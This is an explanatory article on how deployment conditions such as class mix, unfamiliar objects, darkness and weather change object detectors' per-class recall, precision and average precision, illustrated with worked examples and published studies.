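# How deployment environments change the per-class errors of perception models

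## How a perception model's errors are counted class by class

A perception model turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a list of objects with their names and locations. Driving systems use such models to find cars and pedestrians, hospitals use them to find lesions in scans, and orchards use them to count fruit. The most common kind is the object detector, a neural network that draws a rectangle around each object it finds and assigns the object to one of its classes, which are categories such as car, bus or person.

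A detector's error rate differs from class to class. A model that finds nearly every car may miss a fifth of the cyclists, and this gap can widen or reverse when the model moves from the streets where its developers tested it to streets with different vehicles, poorer light or denser crowds. Anyone deciding whether a model is fit for a new deployment setting, meaning the place and conditions in which it works, needs error rates for each class and some idea of how the setting will change them. Measuring these rates requires a convention for counting errors, which is less obvious for detectors than for models that sort whole images into categories.

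### Boxes, scores and matching

A detector outputs a box, a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object it reports. Evaluators compare this output with images in which people have drawn and named a box around every object of interest. The detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the human-drawn one, so evaluators measure their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, give 0.50 and 0.75 as the most common minimum IoU values for a match.

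Suppose a labelled car's box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection passes a cut-off of 0.50. With the same error on a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 high, the boxes share 800 pixels and together cover 4,000, so the IoU is 0.20 and the detection fails. A single cut-off therefore allows much smaller placement errors, in pixels, for narrow or distant objects than for large ones.

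Matching sorts detections and labelled objects into three groups. A true positive is a detection that has the right class and overlaps a labelled object sufficiently. A false positive, or false alarm, is any other detection. A miss, or false negative, is a labelled object with no matching detection. Each object can match only one detection, so three boxes on one car give one true positive and two false positives. Implementations differ on which box counts as the match. Padilla and colleagues use the box with the highest score, while *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, uses the one with the greatest overlap.

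Detection has no true negatives, as *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) notes, because nobody can list all the places in an image where a detector rightly reported nothing. Researchers therefore tend to report false alarms per image or as a share of all detections.

### Recall, precision and their averages

Recall is the share of a class's real objects that the detector finds, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and misses. The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the detections in a class that are correct, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false positives.

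In an invented example, a test set contains five cars and four buses, and a detector outputs ten boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score, with precision and recall for each box's reported class up to that point.

| Score | Reported class | What is there | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car | car 1 | 0.88 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
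| 0.92 | bus | bus 1 | 0.81 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | car | car 2 | 0.79 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.84 | car | bus 2 | 0.83 | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.78 | car | car 3 | 0.74 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.70 | bus | bus 3 | 0.66 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.61 | car | shadow | none | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
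| 0.52 | car | car 4 | 0.71 | true positive | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 0.40 | bus | billboard | none | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.30 | bus | bus 4 | 0.58 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Car 5 has no box. The system discards any detection that scores below the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, it keeps the first eight rows. Cars then have a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.67, and buses have a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 1.00. Reducing the threshold to 0.25 raises bus recall to 0.75 and lowers bus precision to 0.75. As the threshold falls, recall can only rise or stay the same, but precision can rise or fall.

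Average precision (AP) is the area under a class's precision-recall curve, which plots its pairs of precision and recall. Because the raw curve zigzags, evaluators first replace each precision value with the highest precision at that or any higher recall level. Each car found adds 0.20 to recall, and the car with no box adds nothing, so AP for cars is 0.20 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67), or 0.68. Each bus found adds 0.25, so AP for buses is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75), or 0.69.

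The two classes therefore have the same AP, yet at a threshold of 0.50 the detector misses one car in five and half of the buses. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with three sets of detections that share one AP, although the first suffers from false alarms, the second from missed objects and the third from loosely placed boxes. The paper also points out that AP doesn't help in choosing a threshold, because discarding detections can never increase it. For rare classes, the precision-recall curve has few points, so smoothing it can noticeably change the AP. The paper cites a benchmark with about a thousand classes whose validation set had a median of nine labelled objects per class.

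Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and many benchmarks average it again over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. Developers quote mAP more than any other figure, but it can nearly hide the collapse of one class. Suppose a detector has four classes, each with an AP of 0.80. In a new setting, three stay at 0.80 and the fourth falls to 0.20. The mean becomes (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.65. A mild loss spread over all four classes, which is a very different problem, could produce the same drop. With 80 classes, the same collapse would lower mAP by less than 0.01.

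Vision-language models, a newer type that generates boxes as text, often supply no confidence scores. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting litter and waste, reports no mAP for them because any invented ranking would determine the result. Evaluators use F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which presents one such model, computes precision and recall per class but averages each over the classes before combining them into F1, so this score can also hide a failing class.

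### Separating misses, false alarms and mix-ups

Even a class's own AP does not show what kind of error lowered it. The calculation handles each class separately, so the second bus in the example counts twice: as a false alarm for cars and as a miss for buses. A confusion matrix keeps such cases together. To build one, evaluators match boxes to objects regardless of class, then count what the detector reported against what was there. An extra row and column for "background" hold the objects with no detection and the detections with no object, a layout that *microYOLO* (2024), on detectors for very small processors, also uses. At a threshold of 0.50 the example gives:

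| | Labelled car | Labelled bus | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported as car** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reported as bus** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Background (nothing reported)** | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The bus column shows that the detector labelled two of the four buses correctly, labelled one as a car and missed one. Recall for buses is 0.50 because it counts both errors the same way, but their consequences differ. A braking system may respond properly to a mislabelled bus, but it cannot respond to one that is missing from the output. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, group all vehicles together in part of their scoring because they do not consider confusing a car with a truck a safety miss. The grouping would make no sense for a toll camera that charges by vehicle type.

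Bolya and colleagues divide errors more finely, into wrong class, badly placed box, both at once, duplicate, false alarm on background, and missed object. A box counts as badly placed when its IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. To measure how much each type matters, they correct all errors of that type, leave the rest alone and recompute mAP. In the example, where mAP is 0.69, correcting the second bus's class adds 0.17, leaving the undetected car out of the count adds 0.09, and deleting both background false alarms adds 0.05. An older toolkit corrected the types cumulatively, and Bolya and colleagues showed that the order of correction greatly affected how important each type appeared. Their method avoids that problem, but its results still describe mAP over all confidence thresholds, so they may not match the balance of errors at the threshold in use.

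### Distribution shift

All these counts describe the images that evaluators used. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It has two basic forms, which can be described using *y* for an object's class and *x* for its appearance in the image. In label shift, the class frequencies *p*(*y*) change while the appearance of each class, *p*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) sets out this definition formally. For example, a street beside a bus depot has more buses than a suburban street, but the buses look the same. In the other form, *p*(*x* | *y*) itself changes, as when the buses appear at night, behind other traffic or in a shape that the training images lacked. Pure label shift doesn't change the recall of each class, though it can change precision.

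A real move between settings usually changes both how often each class occurs and how it appears. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) calls constant appearance too strong an assumption for many uses, since hospitals with different equipment, for example, produce different data for the same diagnosis. *RLSbench* (2023) studies a relaxed version in which class frequencies may change arbitrarily while the appearance of each class may change a little. The formal limit applies to whichever class's appearance changes most, so one badly affected class is enough to break the assumption. Both papers concern classifiers, which assign one label per input. In a detector, an object's surroundings and neighbours also affect whether it gets a box.

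### A threshold fixed in advance

Software that acts on detections must accept or reject each box, so developers normally fix the confidence threshold before deployment. They usually choose the value that maximizes F1 on validation images. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, uses F2 instead, which gives recall more weight. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best threshold differs between classes, so a single threshold suits some classes better than others even before the environment changes.

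Scores have no common scale either. In *WasteBench*, the detector YOLOE had high precision but very low recall at a threshold of 0.25 because most of its scores were lower. According to *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tests general-purpose vision models on plants, the same object may score 0.78 under one text prompt and 0.15 under another. Without labelled images from the new site, a user must reuse a threshold from other data or label a small sample.

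When the threshold is carried over, a shift in scores changes the errors. Suppose that at dusk every score in the worked example drops by 0.25, while the boxes and their order stay the same. AP does not change, but with the threshold still at 0.50, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60 for cars and from 0.50 to 0.25 for buses.

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran an unchanged person detector on photographs with 17 kinds of artificial degradation to measure how far the best threshold can move. The threshold with the highest F1 fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on pixelated ones. Keeping the clean-image threshold lowered F1 by only about 0.02 on average, compared with the best threshold for each condition, though adapting it raised F1 by 0.07 under the worst kind of blur. Adapting the threshold also raised recall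 from 0.51 to 0.57 but more than doubled false alarms per image. The experiment used one class and only artificial degradation, so it cannot show how differently classes would respond.

The effect looks larger on real driving images. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear daytime scenes so that the detector missed 20% of objects, pooled over classes. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought the figure back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which hardly any driving system could tolerate. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest score the researchers kept.

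Objects with no usable candidate box may account for much of the damage in some shifts. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed objects from ordinary photographs on new natural backgrounds and ran five detectors at a fixed threshold of 0.25. Misses per image rose by 90% to 227%, while the detectors kept 78% to 93% of their AP. The contrast partly reflects the starting miss rate, since a rate of 5% that grows by 227% is still only about 16%. The paper's analysis suggests that the extra misses came mainly from detectors forming fewer usable candidate boxes, and secondarily from lower scores. This matters for the choice of threshold because lowering it cannot recover an object that has no candidate box.

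## How the mix of objects changes precision and confusion between classes

A container port has many trucks and few cyclists, while a university district has the opposite mix. If trucks and cyclists look the same in both places, moving a model from one to the other changes only how common each class is, which is called a pure label shift. The model's recall for each class then stays the same, but its precision changes, and a few counts are enough to predict by how much.

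### Why recall stays fixed and precision moves

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) set out the argument for classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Suppose *p* describes the place where developers tested the model and *q* describes the new place. Under label shift, *p*(*x* | *y*) = *q*(*x* | *y*) for every class *y* and every appearance *x*. The model is fixed and its output *ŷ* depends only on *x*, so the probability of each output for a given true class also stays the same, *q*(*ŷ* | *y*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *y*). This probability is the recall when *ŷ* is the correct class and a confusion rate when *ŷ* is any other class. For example, a model that reports 5% of buses as trucks in one place will also do so in the other.

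For a detector, the argument holds only under the demanding condition that *x* includes everything in the image that affects the object's box, such as the object's distance, its lighting and anything in front of it.

Precision is the probability that a reported truck is a real one, so it depends on how many trucks there are. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January the unchanged model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but a borderline image is more likely to show it in January because more patients have it.

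Confidence scores become inaccurate at a new site for the same reason. Suppose a detected object looks equally like a truck and a bus, and the model was trained on equal numbers of both. A score of 0.50 for each class is reasonable. At a site with a hundred buses for every truck, the object has about a 1% chance of being a truck, but the model still gives that class a score of 0.50.

### Precision as a function of object counts

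With all quantities counted per image at a fixed confidence threshold, precision is:

precision = (recall × objects) / (recall × objects + false detections)

Suppose a detector has a truck recall of 0.80 and produces 0.05 false truck detections per image. The table shows the results for 1,000 images at each of three sites that differ only in the number of real trucks.

| Trucks per image | Real trucks | Trucks found | False trucks | Precision |
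|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 400 | 50 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 16 | 50 | 0.24 |

How much the drop in precision matters depends on how the model is used. A braking system that reacts to false trucks could brake wrongly 50 times at each site, so the drop does not affect it. But a traffic survey at the last site would report 66 trucks in images that contain 20.

Precision can also rise while the detector gets worse. Suppose a site has one truck per image and recall has fallen to 0.60 for some other reason. Precision would be 600 / 650, or 0.92, even though the detector misses twice as large a share of the trucks as before.

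### When the false detections are other objects

The table uses the same number of false truck detections for every site. This assumption is plausible if the false detections come from shadows and billboards and the sites have similar scenery, but it fails if they come from other vehicles.

Suppose all the false trucks are misread buses. The original site has one bus per image, and the detector reports 5% of buses as trucks, which gives the 0.05 false trucks per image. A new site has 0.02 trucks and two buses per image. The false trucks double to 0.10 per image, and truck precision falls to 0.016 / 0.116, or 0.14. At a site with the same number of trucks but only 0.1 buses per image, truck precision would be 0.76. The trucks and the detector's handling of them are the same at these two sites, so the error rate of one class depends on how common another class is.

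*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows the same dependence with a small confusion matrix. A classifier labels 15 of 25 objects of class *x* correctly and mistakes 5 of 15 objects of class *y* for *x*. The precision of *x* is 15 / 20, or 0.75. Doubling the number of *y* objects, with the same error rates, lowers this precision to 15 / 25, or 0.60, while the recall of *x* stays at 0.60.

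In real detectors, false detections on background increase with the number of images, while those caused by misreading objects of another class increase with the number of such objects. Duplicates and badly placed boxes increase with the number of real objects in the detected class, so they do little to change precision when that class becomes rarer.

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, measured this mixture for two detectors on photographs with 20 labelled classes. Among the most confident false detections of vehicles, 31% to 36% were duplicates or badly placed boxes, 30% to 32% were other kinds of vehicle, 11% to 13% were other labelled objects, and 23% to 24% were background. Among those of animals, 51% to 63% were other kinds of animal. Both detectors predate deep learning, so the exact shares are out of date, but they still show how much the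 mixture matters. If 36% of the false trucks in the table were duplicates or badly placed boxes, precision at the last site would be 0.33 instead of 0.24.

Recent measurements suggest that even low confusion rates can make precision poor for a rare class. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) reports that its model correctly identified 115 of 126 minivans and mistook 7 of 1,416 passenger cars and 4 of 1,984 SUVs for minivans. Counting only these three vehicle types, 91% of the vehicles labeled as minivans were minivans. If minivans were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, this precision would fall to about 51%. Cars and SUVs would then outnumber minivans by about 270 to 1, so mislabeling half a percent or less of them would produce nearly as many false minivans as correct ones.

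In *YOLO-APD* (2025), a detector misread 7% of speed limit signs showing 30 as showing 60. At that rate, in a district where 30 signs outnumber 60 signs by 20 to 1, it would report 1.4 false 60 signs for every real one, all in places where the limit is 30.

### Why average precision misleads between sites

AP is an average of precision values, so it also depends on how common a class is. Hoiem and colleagues concluded that this dependence invalidates comparisons of AP between sets with different numbers of objects. They proposed normalised precision, which replaces the actual number of objects in the formula with a constant, about 743 for their test set, but keeps the measured recall and number of false detections. Normalisation can reverse the ranking of two classes. On a test set with 1,201 cars and 213 buses, one of their detectors had an AP of 0.555 for cars and 0.481 for buses. After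 normalisation, the values were 0.517 and 0.574.

Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) tested the effect of class frequency directly in *LVIS*, the paper that introduced a dataset with more than a thousand object classes. They kept a detector's output and the images containing each class fixed, and raised the number of images without that class from 50 to 5,000. AP fell by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This effect is much smaller than in the truck example, likely because AP averages over all thresholds, and the added images contribute few false detections at high thresholds. A system that runs at one fairly low threshold doesn't benefit from this averaging.

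The size of the test set also affects average precision (AP). Gupta and colleagues ran one model on random subsets of their test images, and its AP was 24.8 on 5,000 images but 18.4 on all 20,000. Part of the drop occurs because larger sets contain a higher share of rare classes, which are harder to learn. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this effect lowers AP by roughly 2 points between their validation set and their test set. But AP also fell within each frequency group, such as from 30.1 to 27.2 for the most frequent classes. Simulated classifiers with fixed score distributions showed the same pattern, so AP itself tends to be higher on small test sets.

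A small test set can overstate average precision (AP), as a made-up example shows. Suppose a detector gives every toaster the same score, and a small test set contains one toaster and, with equal probability, either no false detections or two with higher scores. AP is 1.00 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, which averages 0.67. A large set with the same average ratio, a hundred toasters and a hundred higher-scoring false detections, gives an AP of 0.50. A team that compares a large test set from its home site with a small labelled sample from a new site may therefore get too high an AP for the new site, especially for rare classes.

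Scoring rules can also link the results of different classes. Benchmarks usually count only a limited number of detections per image, and Oksuz and colleagues note that this puts classes with few examples at a disadvantage. In *LVIS*, raising the limit from 100 to 300 and removing the minimum score increased AP for the rarest classes from 0.8 to 3.4.

Recall and false detections per image are safer than precision for comparing sites. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes a curve that plots one against the other as the threshold changes. For trucks, this curve removes the influence of how common trucks are, but buses misread as trucks still count as false detections. A confusion matrix can be adjusted to account for these errors. Opitz multiplies the column for each true class by the factor by which that class's frequency changes, which gives the matrix to expect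 under the new mix. The background column has to be measured separately, because the number of buses or trucks doesn't predict how often the new scenery will trigger false alarms. If the local class frequencies are unknown, methods such as that of Lipton and colleagues can estimate them from unlabelled data.

### A study of adaptation with and without a change in mix

Most research on moving detectors between places focuses on changes in appearance. In *Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, a robotics study, Chapman, Dayoub and colleagues (2023) asked whether a detector adapts better to a new place if it has an estimate of the mix of classes there.

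They started from a common form of self-training, in which a "teacher" copy of the detector labels images from the new place and a "student" copy learns from the most confident of these labels. The teacher's weights then move slowly toward the student's. Common classes can get high scores, dominate the automatic labels and so become still more dominant. An earlier method, LabelMatch, sets a separate threshold for each class so that the automatic labels have the same class mix as the original training data, which is the wrong target when the mix has changed.

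Chapman and colleagues replaced that target with a prediction. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to compare each image with phrases such as "a photo of" a bus. They fitted linear models on the labelled images to predict the class mix from these scores, then applied the models to the average scores at the new place. The predictions consistently underestimated the change, so they squared the predicted relative change as a rule of thumb. The resulting estimate was generally three to four times closer to the true mix than the original training mix was, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. They also let the number of automatic labels per image grow as the teacher became more confident.

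All three scenarios began with Cityscapes, a set of street images mainly from German cities. Two then switched to daytime or nighttime images from BDD100K, a larger American driving dataset. The third added artificial fog to the Cityscapes images, which left the class mix unchanged. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| New setting | Does the class mix change? | No adaptation | LabelMatch | Best earlier method | Chapman and colleagues |
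|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, day | yes | 20.6 | 30.3 | 34.9 | 39.2 |
| BDD100K, night | yes, more strongly | 3.8 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 24.2 |
| Artificial fog | no | 24.8 | 43.0 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

The method beat the best earlier one by 4.3 and 4.7 points where the class mix changed and tied with it where the mix did not. This fits the idea that the class mix matters, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the night scenario is also darker and the methods differ in more than how they handle class mix.

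A test of the components on the daytime scenario is more informative. The flexible number of labels raised mAP from 30.3 to 35.4. Replacing the old class mix with the predicted one raised it to 39.2, and using the true mix gave 40.2. The simple prediction therefore added about 4 points, most of the gain from using the true mix. The experiment measures how class mix affects retraining, not how much of the original drop came from the change in mix. The paper gives results by class only for fog, so it is unclear which classes gained when the mix changed.

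Work since this 2023 study has taken up related problems. *Instance-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2026) deals with new places for which the available images contain no target objects. It also describes CAT, a 2024 method that pastes objects from one place into images from the other to counter the bias towards common classes. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) deals with classes that exist in just one of the two places, though only for classifiers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey by Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), warns that making features from two places look alike without regard to class can do harm when the class mix differs.

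### Objects outside the class list

A new place may also contain objects that belong to none of the model's classes. If the truck detector moves to a farming area with 0.2 tractors per image and labels half of them as trucks, this adds 0.10 false trucks per image, as many as the two buses did. The original confusion matrix has no column for tractors, so nobody could have predicted these errors from it. Lipton and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that every class at the new place also occurs in the original data.

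*Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in dense traffic, a model without specific training on cyclists classified a cyclist as a car. The model still drew a box around the cyclist, but a driving system that uses the car label to predict the cyclist's path may predict it badly. Detectors can make such errors with high confidence. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) show a giraffe that a detector labeled as a horse with a score of 0.96.

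Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, measured how often this happens. They collected photographs containing none of the 20 everyday classes their detectors were trained to recognise. One group of images showed objects that resembled one of those classes, such as zebras (similar to horses) or laptops (similar to televisions). Another group showed less similar objects. For each labelled object, they checked whether the detector classified it as one of the 20 classes or failed to place a box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

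One version of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, mislabeled 50% of the unlisted objects that resembled listed ones and missed the other 50%. It mislabeled 23% of the less similar objects and missed 77%. RT-DETR, a newer design, mislabeled 24% of the similar objects and 8% of the others, and missed the rest. An unlisted object that resembles a listed one is thus more likely to cause a false detection and less likely to be missed. These figures come from ordinary photographs at one threshold per detector, so they are weak evidence of how often a driving system would overlook, for example, a fallen tree.

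Developers can add a filter that marks suspicious detections as unknown. Montoya and colleagues set their filters to keep 95% of the detections of known objects. With one of the better filters, the Faster R-CNN detector misnamed 16% of the unlisted objects that resembled known ones and correctly marked 28% as unknown. Lee and colleagues built a filter that compares the features inside each box with those of known classes in boxes of similar size. On standard tests, it scored a known object as more familiar than an unlisted one 91% to 98% of the time.

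Such filters can check only the boxes a detector produces. Montoya and colleagues found that in part of an older benchmark, 59% of the images had no detections, so the usual filter scores did not count the objects in those images. A good filter score therefore does not show that a system will detect unlisted objects.

### When a class keeps its appearance

The calculations above assume that each class looks the same in both places. This is most plausible when the cameras, their mounting and the objects are the same, as when one bus company runs identical vehicles on a busy route and a quiet one. The assumption often fails between countries. Most long-distance trucks in North America have a long bonnet in front of the cab, while most European ones have a flat front. A model trained only on London double-deckers may not recognise an American school bus as a bus. Its recall for buses would then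 change, and so would the rate at which it misclassifies them as trucks.

*DASH* (2025), a study of hallucinations in vision-language models, gives small examples of the same problem. People checking the object detector that the study used as a filter found that it failed to recognise coloured eggs and plush mice. It also did not seem to count trucks or vans as cars, which is a different difficulty, because class definitions may vary between places and datasets. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute shift between datasets partly to differences in how finely labellers divide classes and how tightly they draw boxes. If labellers at a new site count pickups as cars and the original labellers counted them as trucks, measured recall will change even if the streets and the detector are the same.

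The overall appearance of a class can also change when the mix of types within it changes, even if no new designs appear. Suppose the detector finds 90% of box trucks and 50% of tipper trucks. In a city where three quarters of the trucks are box trucks and the rest are tippers, truck recall is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.80. Near a quarry where three quarters are tippers, it is 0.60. Each type looks the same in both places, so this would be a pure label shift if the model had a separate class for each. With a single truck class, the change in mix violates the label-shift assumption that a class looks the same everywhere, and recall falls. Broader classes have more room for such hidden changes. Distance has the same effect, since a site where most trucks are far from the camera has a different mix of easy and hard ones.

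Labeling a sample from the new site and comparing its recall and confusion rates with the original ones tests the label-shift assumption directly. Under pure label shift, the rates should agree apart from sampling error, which is large for rare classes. The vehicle classifier described earlier identified 7 of 10 commercial trucks correctly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. At 0.02 trucks per image, finding 100 trucks takes about 5,000 images. Where trucks are rare, truck precision is most fragile and the assumption used to predict it is hardest to check.

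## How darkness, glare and weather affect each class differently

Darkness, glare and weather change how objects look to the camera, which lowers a detector's recall, much more for some classes than for others. Recall for trucks, for example, stays the same at two sites only if trucks look the same at both. In published tests, detectors do worse at night than by day, but the size of the drop and the classes affected vary widely between tests.

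### From less light to a missed object

Photons arrive at a camera pixel at random, so if a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. This noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100 photons. A dark coat may differ in brightness from the hedge behind it by less than 10%, so in dim light the noise can hide a pedestrian's outline.

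A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs moving objects. Suppose an object one metre wide covers 50 pixels when it is 20 metres away. A car crossing the view at that distance at 10 metres per second blurs across 1 pixel in a 1/500-second exposure and about 17 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure. A person walking across at 1.5 metres per second blurs across 2.5 pixels in the longer exposure, a tenth of the width of a half-metre-wide body.

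*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes the night images in BDD100K, an American driving dataset, as much darker than the daytime ones, with harsh bright lights and low dynamic range. Dynamic range is the span between the darkest and brightest details an image can hold. Oncoming headlights can exceed it and leave a white patch that hides whatever is beside them. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, anything without its own lights looks even darker.

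Fog mainly reduces contrast. In a standard model, an object at distance *d* keeps a fraction e^(−β*d*) of its contrast, where β depends on the density of the fog. With a visibility of 200 metres (β of about 0.015 per metre), a pedestrian keeps 64% of their contrast at 30 metres and 22% at 100 metres, so moderate fog mostly makes a detector miss distant objects. Rain and snow add streaks and drops on the windscreen, and wet roads reflect lamps, which can trigger false detections.

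Darkness, glare and bad weather all make an object look less like the detector's training examples, so its confidence score tends to fall. If the threshold is fixed, the detector first misses the objects whose scores were just above it. For some other objects, it never produces a usable candidate box.

### Why classes respond differently

An object's size matters because a network can average noise over the object's pixels. Averaging over *n* pixels reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*. That factor is 49 for a pedestrian who covers 2,400 pixels, but only 12 at four times the distance, where the same pedestrian covers 150 pixels. Small objects are also harder to detect in general, so less noise is enough to make a detector miss them. *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection* (Bernotas, 2026) compared five detectors on BDD100K images from all times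 of day. The best three had an AP of 0.10 to 0.13 for small objects and 0.52 to 0.55 for large ones.

Vehicles have lamps, and road signs and number plates reflect headlights back towards the driver. Pedestrians usually have neither lamps nor reflective surfaces. But lamps help a detector only if its training images included them. A bus that looks like a large painted box by day may look like a row of lit windows at night, and daytime training images rarely show it that way.

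Even if darkness degrades all images equally, it can cause more errors for classes that are rare in the training data. If buses have far fewer training examples than cars and start with lower confidence scores, the same drop in every score pushes a larger share of buses than cars below the detection threshold.

### A test in fog, rain, snow and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then ran them without adaptation on images from ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of the detectors belong to YOLO, a family of fast one-stage models, and the other two are Faster R-CNN and DETR, an early transformer-based design. The table shows how far AP at an IoU cut-off of 0.50 fell relative to clear BDD100K test images. Each range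 covers the five detectors.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0% | 22–34% |
| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |
| Mean of the four | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% |

Night was the worst condition for every class and every detector. For people, performance fell almost entirely because the detectors missed more of them. The medium-sized YOLOv8 detector found 54% of people on clear days and 32% at night, while its precision rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78.

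Mahin and colleagues define their measure, Drop, so that any improvement counts as zero. Buses therefore have a Drop of zero in the fog column, although their AP rose by 8% to 25%. These gains helped keep the mean stable while AP for people fell by about a tenth.

They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's scores and the share of its detections that are correct. For the three YOLO detectors, it stayed below 0.03 in every condition and was slightly lower at night than on clear days, even though the detectors missed far more objects at night. The calculation includes only the boxes a detector reports, so a user who monitors calibration alone would not notice the missed pedestrians.

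### How much of the loss comes from light

Mahin and colleagues conclude that changes in illumination are the main factor limiting camera-based detection across these conditions. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the clear and adverse images come from different datasets, which differ in much more than lighting.

The images in BDD100K come from American cities, including New York, San Francisco and San Jose, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded the images for *ACDC* in Switzerland with one type of action camera. They mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, and kept only the footage where the adverse condition was intense. Their annotators also consulted clear-weather images of the same places to label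 regions that they could not identify from the adverse image alone. If the boxes in the detection test follow those labels, some of the objects that detectors miss are ones that a person could not have seen in the adverse image either.

The mix of objects also changed. The next table compares the two test sets and shows the fall in recall, which does not depend directly on how common a class is.

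| Class | Objects in training | Per 100 images, clear day | Per 100 images, night | Night fall in AP | Night fall in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 1,115 | 411 | 22–34% | 15–27% |
| Person | 16,784 | 119 | 170 | 35–49% | 34–44% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 62 | 5 | 73–91% | 25–61% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 21 | 12 | 77–88% | 58–82% |

Trucks were about 14 times rarer in the night images, which is enough to lower truck precision sharply. If the medium-sized YOLOv8 detector had kept its clear-day recall and number of false truck detections per image at the same confidence threshold, its truck precision would still have fallen from 0.65 to 0.12, close to the measured 0.13. The 73% to 91% fall in truck AP therefore overstates how much harder trucks are to find at night. The fall in recall is a better guide, although it is based on only 22 trucks.

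Buses remain the class with the lowest recall, and their detection can worsen sharply even in daylight. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded each adverse condition separately, so their rain and snow images show daytime scenes. In those images, bus AP fell by 45% to 68%, while car AP fell by at most 15%. Unfamiliar vehicles could explain part of the difference, because Swiss buses and trucks may differ more from American ones than cars do. The fog results are evidence against that explanation, since the smallest YOLO detector found 74% of the Swiss buses in fog, compared with 49% of the American buses in clear weather. Fog cannot make a bus easier to see, so the 23 buses in the fog images were probably closer to the camera or easier to detect for some other reason.

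Mahin and colleagues count 1,661 rain images, but Sakaridis and colleagues selected 1,000 for labelling and withheld the labels for half of them. Mahin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

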